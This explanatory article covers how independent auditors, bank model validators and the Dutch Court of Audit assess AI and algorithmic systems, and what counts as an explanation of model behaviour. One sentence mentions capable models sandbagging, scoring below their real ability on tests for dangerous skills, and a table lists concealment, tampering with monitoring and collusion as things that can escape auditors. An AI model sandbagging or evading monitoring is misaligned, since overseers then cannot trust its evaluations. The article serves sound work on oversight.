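# Auditing AI systems: how independent auditors assess generative AI and press developers to explain model behaviour

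## What an audit is and what counts as an explanation

In an AI audit, someone independent of an AI system's makers gathers evidence about the system, compares it with a written standard, and gives a conclusion that other people can rely on. The practice borrows from financial auditing, where outsiders check a company's accounts for investors who cannot check for themselves. The newest subject of AI audits is generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, usually by running a very large neural network that even its makers only partly understand.

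At some point in such an audit, the auditor asks the technical team why the system did one particular thing and how they know. For example, an insurer's staff might use a language model to read incoming claims and recommend which ones a fraud investigator should see. If the model flags a storm damage claim, somebody on the team will have a reason ready, perhaps because the model wrote one. The auditor also wants evidence that this is why the model flagged the claim, and often there isn't any.

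How much a reader can conclude from an audit depends on who did it and who paid for it, what the auditor got to see, what explanation the auditor asked for, what the developer changed afterwards, and what outsiders could learn from the result. Policymakers are debating most of these points. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an essay from the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes the range of proposals by September 2026, which included independent audits of particular uses, outside assessors embedded in AI companies, and a government body that approves systems before release. It warns that a badly designed scheme could do more to protect AI companies than people.

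### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants call a job of this kind an assurance engagement. Their definitions fit AI with little change, because the international standard behind them already covers non-financial subjects such as sustainability reports and compliance with the law. The Australian version, AUASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2017), was in force until late 2022 and sets out the parts of an engagement. A responsible party answers for the thing under examination (here, the insurer's claims department). An auditor gathers enough evidence of good enough quality and measures the thing against criteria. The auditor then writes a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of the report's intended users.

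Those users must include someone other than the responsible party, or there is no engagement. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), allows that person to belong to the same organisation. For example, the board may read a report on a claims department that management runs.

Under AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, audit criteria should be relevant, complete, neutral and understandable, and reliable enough for different auditors to get reasonably consistent results. A vague expectation such as "the assistant treats customers fairly" does not qualify, because it gives an auditor nothing to measure. An auditor could measure whether "the assistant flags fewer than two in every hundred honest claims, and each flag cites a document in the file", although someone would still have to decide which claims were honest.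 In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing the most capable models.

Either the company or the auditor can do the measuring. In an attestation engagement, the insurer measures its own error rate and publishes the figure, and the auditor checks whether that statement is materially wrong. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the error rate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own metrics, presumably because a company could choose metrics that flatter it.

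### How sure the auditor is

Auditors give conclusions at two levels of confidence. After extensive work, they can give reasonable assurance, which is worded positively: "In our opinion, the assistant met the criteria." Limited assurance is based on less work and is worded negatively: "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the assistant did not meet the criteria." For limited assurance, auditors rely mostly on questions to staff and broad comparisons of figures, use smaller samples, and do little or no testing of the company's controls.

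Neither reasonable nor limited assurance is a guarantee. Auditors test samples, use judgement, and rely on evidence that is mostly persuasive rather than conclusive, which is why AUASB places even reasonable assurance below absolute assurance. Limited assurance ranges from barely worth having to just short of reasonable. Two limited assurance reports can therefore provide quite different levels of assurance, and a reader has to check the summary of the auditor's work to see how much each provides.

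Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They treat the second level as the counterpart of reasonable assurance, and concede that some standards in other fields would not count work at the first level as an audit.

| Level | Typical work | Rough cost | What can escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
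| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing from outside | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and a partial view of the model's internals | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the sample |
| 3, high | Several years, with a full view of every model | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
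| 4, very high | Continuous, with surprise inspections of sites and hardware | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they described the first level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. In their example of a typical first-level conclusion, auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion is useful, but it doesn't establish that the system is safe.

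### Audits, tests and certificates

A test produces evidence, and it becomes part of an audit when someone independent compares the result with criteria and draws a conclusion. The meanings of related terms are less settled. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a guide from a British government digital office, uses "testing" for work on the whole system, including its interfaces and infrastructure, and "evaluation" for work on the model inside it. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming one specific claim.

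The glossary in *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), from RTAU, a British government unit for responsible technology, defines certification as an independent body attesting that a product, organisation or person has met objective standards. Accreditation is a check on those who test and certify. The same glossary defines a "bias audit" as submitting inputs and observing outputs, for instance two equally good CVs under a white British and a South Asian name, which an accountant would call a test. AI researchers use "audit" loosely too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations that aim to identify risks and improve transparency, and its definition doesn't mention a conclusion for outside users. So "audited" on a product page may mean anything from an afternoon of prompting to months of work.

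### Who pays, and who reads the report

An auditor who stands to lose from reporting bad news is poorly placed to audit. IESBA (2025), the international ethics board for accountants, lists five threats to an auditor's objectivity. Self-interest is the most obvious, because the client pays the auditor. Self-review arises when auditors judge their own earlier work, as when a consultancy helps the insurer design its assistant and then audits it. Familiarity comes from a long or close relationship. Advocacy means promoting the client's position, and intimidation means pressure that keeps the auditor from acting objectively. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026) applies the same framework to auditors' independence.

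Several of these problems are worse in AI. Financial auditors commonly worry when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of their firm's fees, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm may struggle to stay below that limit. Many of the experts also hold shares in the companies they would examine, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from direct holdings and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Assessors also depend on developers for access. Developers take part voluntarily, so an assessor who embarrasses one may not get to see its next model.

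Paying the auditor a fixed fee regardless of the result does not solve this, because the auditor may still hope for the next contract. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay instead. There is little evidence on such schemes, but in India, auditors of polluting factories reported more truthfully once their pay came from a central pool and the factories no longer chose them.

Several bodies can give assurance without having built or run the system, and they differ mainly in whom they answer to. Internal audit is a unit inside the organisation that examines management's work and reports to the board. Model validators, common in banks, check models that colleagues built and usually report through the risk department. Outside firms work under a contract, most often with the company they examine. Public audit offices generally report to a parliament and often have a legal right to the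 information they need, while the others have to negotiate access.

People who write about AI disagree over whether internal audit belongs on this list. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, argue that internal auditors can work more deeply and continuously than most outsiders because they are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too close to the company to provide credible assurance on its own. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that organisations rarely share internal results with outsiders. Both sides can be right because they are considering different readers. A board may learn a great deal from its internal auditors even if customers learn nothing because they never see the report.

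### What counts as an explanation

Writers on AI often conflate transparency, explainability and auditability. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability is the degree to which people can get true and usable reasons for what the system did. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be independently assessed against set standards. The insurer could publish every document it owns and still not know why the storm claim was flagged. An auditor with good logs and clear criteria could nonetheless examine the assistant.

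NIST, the American standards agency, defines the terms differently. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), now under revision, transparency answers "what happened", explainability "how", and interpretability "why". Two requirements from a NIST draft, summarised by a law firm in *Can AI Explain Itself?*, are more useful to an auditor: an explanation should be meaningful to the person receiving it, and it should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. Researchers call the second property faithfulness, and an explanation can lack it even when it reads smoothly and fully satisfies the customer.

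The storm claim could come with any of four kinds of explanation.

- **A readable model.** Suppose the insurer had used a points table instead of a language model: three points for a policy under sixty days old, two for missing photographs, referral at five. The calculation is the explanation, and an auditor can redo it by hand. The price may be accuracy, since a simple model can miss patterns that a complex one picks up.
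- **A post-hoc account.** Here a separate method works on a model that nobody can read directly. It might alter the claim piece by piece and find that with an older policy the fraud score drops from 0.8 to 0.3. That is real information about what the score responds to. It remains an approximation from outside, and another method may rank the causes differently.
- **The model's own written reasoning**, or chain of thought. Before its recommendation the model writes that the repair invoice predates the storm. An auditor can check the date. Whether the date caused the flag is another matter, because the reasoning is itself generated text, and experimenters have measured how often such text leaves out what really moved the answer.
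- **Evidence from internal activity.** Interpretability researchers study the signals inside the network. They might find a pattern that tracks the claimant's neighbourhood, suppress it, and see the flag disappear. Intervening in this way gives direct evidence of a cause, though it takes specialists, time and access that few auditors have, and it usually covers only a part of what the network did.

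People also use "explanation" to mean the record of a system's data, versions and decisions. An auditor can learn from it which model version handled the claim, what instructions the insurer had given it, and who approved them. The record doesn't show how the network got from the claim to the flag, but it may still explain the flag if it shows that a manager had told the assistant to treat every new policy as suspicious. Such records take little work compared with research on a network's internals, yet Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

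### What generative AI makes harder

An auditor can count how often an older fraud model's scores were wrong. A generative assistant instead writes a paragraph, which may give the right recommendation with a wrong reason or refer to an invented document, so someone has to judge each answer against criteria that rarely cover every case.

The answers also vary, because most systems pick each word partly at random. A system sent the same claim twenty times might flag it seventeen times and approve it three times. So an auditor has to send the claim repeatedly and report the finding as a rate, with the number of runs. An explanation of one answer may not hold for the next.

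After an audit, the insurer can change what the assistant does without touching the model, by altering its instructions, a filter or the database it searches. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings state the conditions they depend on and expire when those conditions no longer hold. New models also arrive often, and Gomez and colleagues cite a major release roughly every 110 days.

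Finally, the insurer is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model with customers or staff. Another company, the developer, trained the model and may tell its customers little about it. The claims team can describe its own instructions and tests, but beyond that, "how do you know?" is a question for the developer. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. *Mind the Gap*, an earlier paper from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, judged assurance workable for some narrow uses of AI but still in its infancy for generative models. The first pilots on frontier systems have taken place since then, but an audit of a deployer still depends on the developer.

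### How much the auditor gets to see

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, as any customer does. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its internal activity as it runs. Grey-box access is between the two and may include the chain of thought, the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, or samples of internal logs.

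The level of access limits the kind of explanation an auditor can ask for. Black-box access is enough for repeated tests and some post-hoc methods, but evidence from a model's internal activity requires white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argues that auditors need more than black-box access, and Anthropic, a frontier developer, has run an exercise that measured the difference. An auditor who has the weights but no tools to study them is not much better off, because the weights are billions of numbers. The weights also don't show whether the company followed its own release rules. To check that, the auditor needs documents and interviews.

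Developers have a fair reason to withhold model weights, since a leak would give others their main asset. Auditors in other fields address similar concerns by working at the company's premises or on its monitored computers, and the same arrangements could work for AI audits.

### Explanation or tested behaviour

People who agree on all of this still divide over whether an auditor needs an explanation in the first place.

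One view holds that tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the assistant flags storm claims because of the invoice dates, it will probably handle claims from a hailstorm sensibly. If it relies on the layout of one repair firm's invoices, it may pass every test on last year's claims and fail as soon as that firm changes its template. An auditor can tell these cases apart only by knowing why the assistant flags a claim. Some capable models may also score below their real ability on tests for dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

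The other view, which draws on medicine, is that a measured error rate is worth more than a causal explanation nobody can confirm. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show how it works until 1971. Doctors were reasonable to prescribe it in the meantime, and they still prescribe drugs whose mechanism is uncertain, relying on trials and on monitoring patients afterwards. Plausible mechanisms have also often misled doctors. For AI systems, NIST similarly notes that people often assess whether a deployed system is valid and reliable through ongoing testing or monitoring.

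Even a long series of clean tests can't rule out a low failure rate. If a system fails at rate p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 3/n. A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with three failures in a thousand, or 1,500 a year for an insurer with half a million annual claims, assuming the test claims resemble the real ones. The comparison with medicine is also weak here, because an assistant may change from one month to the next while aspirin remains the same molecule.

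Which view is more useful seems to depend on the statement being audited. Good testing can support a statement about a rate, such as "flags fewer than two honest claims in a hundred", provided that someone repeats the tests after each change. But a low overall error rate does very little to prove a statement about causes, such as "does not use the neighbourhood as a stand-in for ethnicity". Nor can it explain to the woman whose storm claim went to the fraud investigator why this happened to her.

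## Lending decisions: model validators and the duty to give reasons

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give rejected applicants the reasons for the decision. Large banks also employ model validators, who question the builders of a credit model and can keep it out of use until they get good answers. Lending is probably the longest-running case of independent reviewers demanding explanations of models, though nearly all that experience has been with models that produce a single number.

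A validator mostly wants an explanation to show whether the bank will lose money by relying on the model, while an applicant wants to know what counted against her. She may not find out even if the model predicts defaults very well.

### Effective challenge

For fifteen years, American validators worked from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. It came from the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed.

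The agencies thought that effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with loan volume has little incentive to find fault with a model that approves more loans. One who can't follow the mathematics has to rely on the builders' explanation. Even a skilled and impartial validator achieves nothing if the head of lending can ignore the report. The agencies suggested that a bank could demonstrate influence by pointing to cases in which validation had changed a model or its use.

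Validation was generally done by people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. Builders could run some of the tests if someone independent reviewed the work critically and did more of their own. The bank could also hire an outside firm. The bank paid in either case, but it also had a reason to want the model's faults found, because a bank that approves bad loans loses its own money. That incentive is much weaker when a model wrongly refuses good applicants, because the bank loses only the profit it would have made on them.

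Suppose a bank builds a model to score applicants for a credit card. Under the 2011 guidance, the validators would start with its design. They would read the builders' documentation, ask why the builders chose each variable and what alternatives they compared, and vary the inputs. If an extra $100 of annual income moved the predicted risk of default from 4 to 9 per cent, the model would be unstable, and the builders would have to explain why. The validators would also examine the data. A model built on data from people who applied in a branch during an economic boom may be less accurate for people who apply online in a recession.

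Once the model was in use, monitoring would include cases where loan officers overrode it. If they did so often, or if their decisions were consistently better than the model's, the model probably needed revision. Validators would also compare its scores with those of another model, although agreement is only weak evidence that the scores are right, because both models may be wrong.

Finally, the validators would compare predictions with outcomes. Say the model gave each of 1,000 customers a 4 per cent risk of default, and 60 defaulted instead of the expected 40. If customers default independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6, so a gap of 20 is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 customers and six defaults instead of the expected four, the gap could easily be chance. But customers don't default independently in a recession, so the validators would have to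 work out whether the builders had left something important out of the model or the economy had got worse.

The 2011 guidance thus called for both an account of why the model works and a record of how well it has worked, the two things people argue over in AI auditing. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were resolved. If they could not be fixed within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model. Control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use, and any exceptions they granted should be temporary. The bank's internal auditors were separately responsible for checking that the validators did this work properly.

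Validators can usually see everything about a model their colleagues built, but less about one the bank buys, because vendors regard parts of their products as proprietary. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to obtain the vendor's test results and evidence of how it had developed the model. Without full access to the code, a bank might have to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others.

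Outsiders learn almost nothing from validation, because the reports go to managers and to bank examiners who ask for them. Banks don't generally publish how often their validators stop a model, so it's hard to say how much validators have used the power the guidance describes.

### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, is mostly less strict than the earlier text, but it retains effective challenge and still recommends that the people who carry it out have expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes.

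| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks mainly concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Response to serious faults | No use, or tightly limited use, until the bank fixes them; rejection if it can't | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model |
| Use before validation is complete | Possible if, for example, data are scarce, with warnings and extra controls | Also possible for "an urgent business need", with warnings and suitable controls |
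| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Generative AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

Under the new text, a bank will also face no supervisory criticism solely for not following it. Examiners can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. Where it is impractical to evaluate the theory behind a model, the agencies suggest that validators might use "interpretability measures" or compare it with other models. Since these are alternatives, a bank could follow the guidance without ever asking for an explanation of how a complex credit model reached its scores.

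The agencies put the exclusion of generative AI in a footnote. They call generative and agentic systems (those that carry out tasks on their own) novel and rapidly evolving, and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their existing risk management. Conventional machine learning remains covered. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. That request was still being planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). American Banker complained in *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that bankers would have to sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves.

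They did get some help in November, when the OCC gave its examiners a framework titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term follows an executive order and covers what the agency used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) includes credit decisions among the uses examiners may look at and suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, but it sets no requirements for banks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for such systems, and their opacity may make outcomes harder to explain.

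PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that AI had become a topic in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for their examiners. But a validator who objects to a language model in lending can't point to a federal text that tells the bank to stop using it, so the validator's power depends mainly on the bank's own policy.

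### Reasons for a refusal

Lenders that use generative AI are not exempt from the duty to give reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, either in that notice or on request. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards is not sufficient.

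The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. If the age of the car counted against a car loan, the lender has to give that as a reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with her reliability. But the lender doesn't need to explain how or why a factor hurt her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying the residence was too short. The commentary also discourages giving more than four reasons, because a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant.

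When a lender uses a points-based score, the commentary offers two ways to find the main reasons for a decision, and they can give different answers. The lender can compare the applicant with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for her level of debt and 10 for her payment history. People who only just qualified average 40 and 25, so her biggest shortfall is in debt, at 20 points against 15 for payment history. All applicants average 45 and 40, so by that comparison her biggest shortfall is in payment history, at 30 points against 25 for debt. Both answers are true and lawful, so even with a model simple enough to calculate by hand, the main reason depends on whom the lender compares her with.

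The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, addressed more complicated models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by claiming that its algorithm is too complex to understand. In a footnote, it added that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to check that these are accurate. Lawyers writing on JD Supra advised lenders to understand their models well enough to give clear and accurate reasons, and warned that using someone else's model was no defence. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders that ticking the closest reason on its sample form doesn't protect them if that reason is inaccurate or too general.

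Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's digest, lists several items on credit refusals by AI among those withdrawn together. The bureau withdrew only its reading of the law. Lenders still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons, and it would be risky for a lender to tell a court that its model was too complicated to explain. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that state examiners, private plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted some of the withdrawn positions.

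### Dividing up a prediction

A complex model has no points to compare, so lenders need another way to find the main reasons. Many use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a widely used version for machine learning. It treats the features of an application as the cooperating parties and the prediction as what they produce.

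Suppose a model predicts an applicant's risk of default using only her debt and late payments. It puts her risk at 0.30 with neither feature, 0.50 with debt alone, 0.40 with late payments alone, and 0.70 with both. The two features together therefore raise her predicted risk by 0.40. Debt's share of that increase depends on the order in which the features are added. Debt adds 0.20 if it is added first and 0.30 if it is added after late payments. Its Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, which is 0.25.

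| Order | Added by debt | Added by late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then late payments | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Late payments, then debt | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Debt accounts for 0.25 and late payments for 0.15, which add up to the whole rise of 0.40. The same procedure works for any number of features, but the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software for complex models often has to estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

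The applicant can learn from this that both features counted against her and that debt counted more. This is roughly what American law entitles her to know. She might well conclude that she should pay off some debt and apply again, but she may be wrong.

The calculation doesn't include the lender's cut-off, so the attribution is 0.25 and 0.15 wherever the cut-off is set. What she would have to change does depend on the cut-off. We assume for now that fixing a problem has the same effect as leaving that feature out. Her risk would then fall to 0.40 if she reduced her debt, or to 0.50 if she fixed the other problem. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.55, she could do either and get the loan. If the cut-off is 0.45, only reducing her debt would work, and if it is 0.35, she would have to fix both.

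The assumption is also doubtful, because leaving debt out usually means averaging the model's predictions over other people's debts, and her risk if she owed nothing could be much lower than that average. Software packages differ in how they fill in a missing feature, so two of them can produce different values for the same applicant and model. She also can't do much about her late payments, which generally stay on an American credit file for seven years. And because the model captures only a correlation between large debts and default, her score may improve if she borrows from her brother to clear her credit card, even though her ability to repay stays the same.

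A lender could instead tell her what would have changed the decision, for example that it would have approved her if she had owed $4,000 less. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such statements in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They are easier to act on, but dozens may be true of a single refusal, and the lender chooses which to mention. An extra $6,000 of income, for instance, might also have got her approved.

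### A phone contract in Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered how much explanation an applicant can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached the result. The data protection authority and then an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, but the city authority responsible for enforcement refused to act because it considered that Dun & Bradstreet had already provided enough. CK appealed, and a Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

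In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the Court held that people in CK's position have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court thought it might be enough to tell CK how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual statements above.

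Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal one, but the Court held that national law can't decide the matter in advance. A company that believes an explanation would expose its secrets has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she gets to see. This lets an official examine a method that the company won't show to the public, which is a useful precedent for AI auditors, who often face the same objection when they request access.

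CK's demand also went to the firm that produced the score, since the phone company might have known little more than the result. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court had held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the business that receives it relies heavily on it. The maker of a score can therefore owe an explanation to someone who was never its customer. The judgment in CK's case left the Vienna court to work out what CK would receive, several years after the phone company refused CK a €10 contract.

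The EU's AI Act adds two duties. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Developers must also supply instructions that cover a system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 86 gives a person affected by a significant decision the right to have the deployer explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions in which a human relied on the system's output, whereas CK's right applies to automated decisions. Article 86 would not have helped the woman with the storm claim, because the Act's high-risk list covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not claims on a house.

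Articles 13 and 86 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 13 now applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 kept its original date, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 either. An applicant refused credit today would therefore probably struggle to rely on Article 86.

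### What readable models cost

A lender could avoid most of the trouble with post-hoc explanations by using a readable model. If that model is less accurate, though, the lender will refuse some people who would have repaid and approve others who won't.

Some evidence suggests that readable models predict less well. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets. The industry's standard method, logistic regression, adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Several less readable methods predicted better, including random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. But more complexity did not always help. *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (Gunnarsson and colleagues, 2021) found that neural networks with many layers did no better than those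 with one, and recommended another tree-based method over both.

Small improvements can be worth having. If a lender with 100,000 loans cuts its default rate from 5.0 to 4.8 per cent, it avoids 200 defaults. At a loss of $8,000 each, that saves $1.6 million.

Those comparisons mostly set complex models against a fairly simple readable model, and a better readable model can close much of the gap. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain predictions on about 10,000 applications for home equity credit. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, built a model that sorts the features into a few groups, scores each group and combines the scores, so a person can follow the whole calculation. The more common approach would have been to train a black box and then explain it. Their model was about as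 accurate as the black-box models they tried.

The FICO data favoured a readable model. They had only 23 features, most of which already summarised part of a person's credit history, so experts had done much of the pattern-finding in advance. A lender working from millions of raw bank transactions might lose more accuracy by insisting on a readable model. On ordinary application data, readable models seem to lose little accuracy, and sometimes none. A bank that wants to use a black box could reasonably be required to show its validators the best readable model it could build and how much worse that model was. The state faces the same choice between readable and black-box models when it uses algorithms to decide whom to check for welfare fraud.

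### Why language models are harder

All of this is harder to apply to a language model that reads an application and recommends a decision. Shapley values require features that each mean something on their own, such as debt, but a language model receives text. An auditor could treat each word as a feature, but a 1,000-word application would have 2^1000 combinations of words. Deleting words at random also produces gibberish unlike anything the model will receive in use, so its behaviour on that text is a poor guide to its behaviour on real applications. The word "not" may also get a large share of the credit, which would not explain the decision to the applicant.

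The auditor would also have to decide what to explain, because a language model may write several paragraphs before it recommends a refusal, whereas a credit model outputs one number. The auditor could measure the probability of the word "refuse" at the end, but much of the explanation may lie in the paragraphs before it.

Validators would have trouble too. They can ask the builders of a credit model why they included each variable, but nobody chose the variables in a language model, and the developer is unlikely to let a bank inspect the training data. It can also take a year or more to find out whether borrowers default, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

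A language model can write a plausible reason for refusing a loan, such as "insufficient income", but that may not be why it refused. The lender can partly test the reason by raising the income in the application and running it again. If the model refused the original in 17 of 20 runs and the altered version in 16 of 20, income was probably not the main reason. The lender has to change the salary on the payslips as well as on the form, because a mismatch gives the model a new reason to refuse.

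A more cautious lender could use the language model only to extract the applicant's income, debts and late payments from documents, and have a readable model make the decision from those figures. The language model could still misread a payslip, but an employee could check the figure against the document, and the applicant could dispute it.

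## Dutch public auditors and the algorithms of the state

Welfare claimants who distrust the state's algorithms can't go to another provider, as a bank's customers can. In the Netherlands, officials used an algorithm to help decide which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), they wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. The data protection authority found the algorithm's use of nationality discriminatory. In February 2020, a court ruled against SyRI, a system that combined files from several public bodies to look for tax and benefit fraud. The court held that the law behind SyRI infringed people's privacy unacceptably, partly because outsiders couldn't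 verify how the system worked. The government stopped using SyRI immediately.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) began its first audit of government algorithms at about the same time. It is the national audit office, not a court. It checks the ministries' annual reports, and it reports to parliament.

### The Court's audit framework

The Court found no practical, comprehensive criteria for auditing algorithms, so it assembled its own from existing laws and standards and published them in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The criteria cover four areas, with ethical questions spread among them.

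For governance, the auditor checks whether the algorithm has a clear purpose, who is responsible for it, and what the organisation has agreed with any outside supplier. For data and model, the auditor checks whether the data represent the people the algorithm will assess, and whether anyone guards against bias and monitors the output. The privacy questions, such as whether the organisation collects more personal data than it needs, come mostly from EU data protection law. For IT controls, the auditor checks who can change the code and whether the system logs changes.

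Several of the framework's questions concern explanation. The organisation should record why it made its design choices, and the people affected should be able to understand the logic and the data. The auditor also checks whether the builders tried to balance explainability against performance, since a readable model may be less accurate. But the framework doesn't require the auditor to pick one decision, ask for the reason and test whether that reason is the true one. This hardly matters for a decision tree, because anyone can follow the branches to the result, but it would matter a great deal for a language model.

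The Court tried the framework on three algorithms and found two complications. The builders of one algorithm had deliberately made it flag problem applications without showing what the problem was, so that officials would investigate for themselves instead of copying the computer's answer. In another case, the organisation had complied with privacy law by not keeping the data, so the auditors could not check afterwards whether the algorithm had treated people fairly.

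### Nine algorithms

In 2022 the Court audited nine algorithms from different policy areas, using different techniques. It chose algorithms that greatly affected people or businesses and that it thought organisations were most likely to misuse. It included only algorithms already in use, not pilots. Because the Court selected for risk, we can't use its results to estimate what proportion of all government algorithms would fail.

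An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important element. Three passed, as the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) sets out.

| What the algorithm does | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Data exchange | Passed |
| Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Passed |
| Alerts municipalities to welfare payments worth checking | Data exchange | Passed |
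| Helps assess housing benefit claims | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Helps assess state pension claims | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Scores businesses' claims for Covid support | Risk model | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Search function | Failed on several counts |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Failed on several counts |
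| Forecasts where and when crime will occur | Learning algorithm | Failed on several counts |

Most of the failures had little to do with opaque mathematics. Six organisations didn't know whether access to the algorithm and its data was limited to authorised staff, a weakness the Court had been finding in government IT for years. Most had not checked for bias. The police had not tested for it, although their crime forecasts were trained on past records and could send officers back to any neighbourhoods they had once watched more closely.

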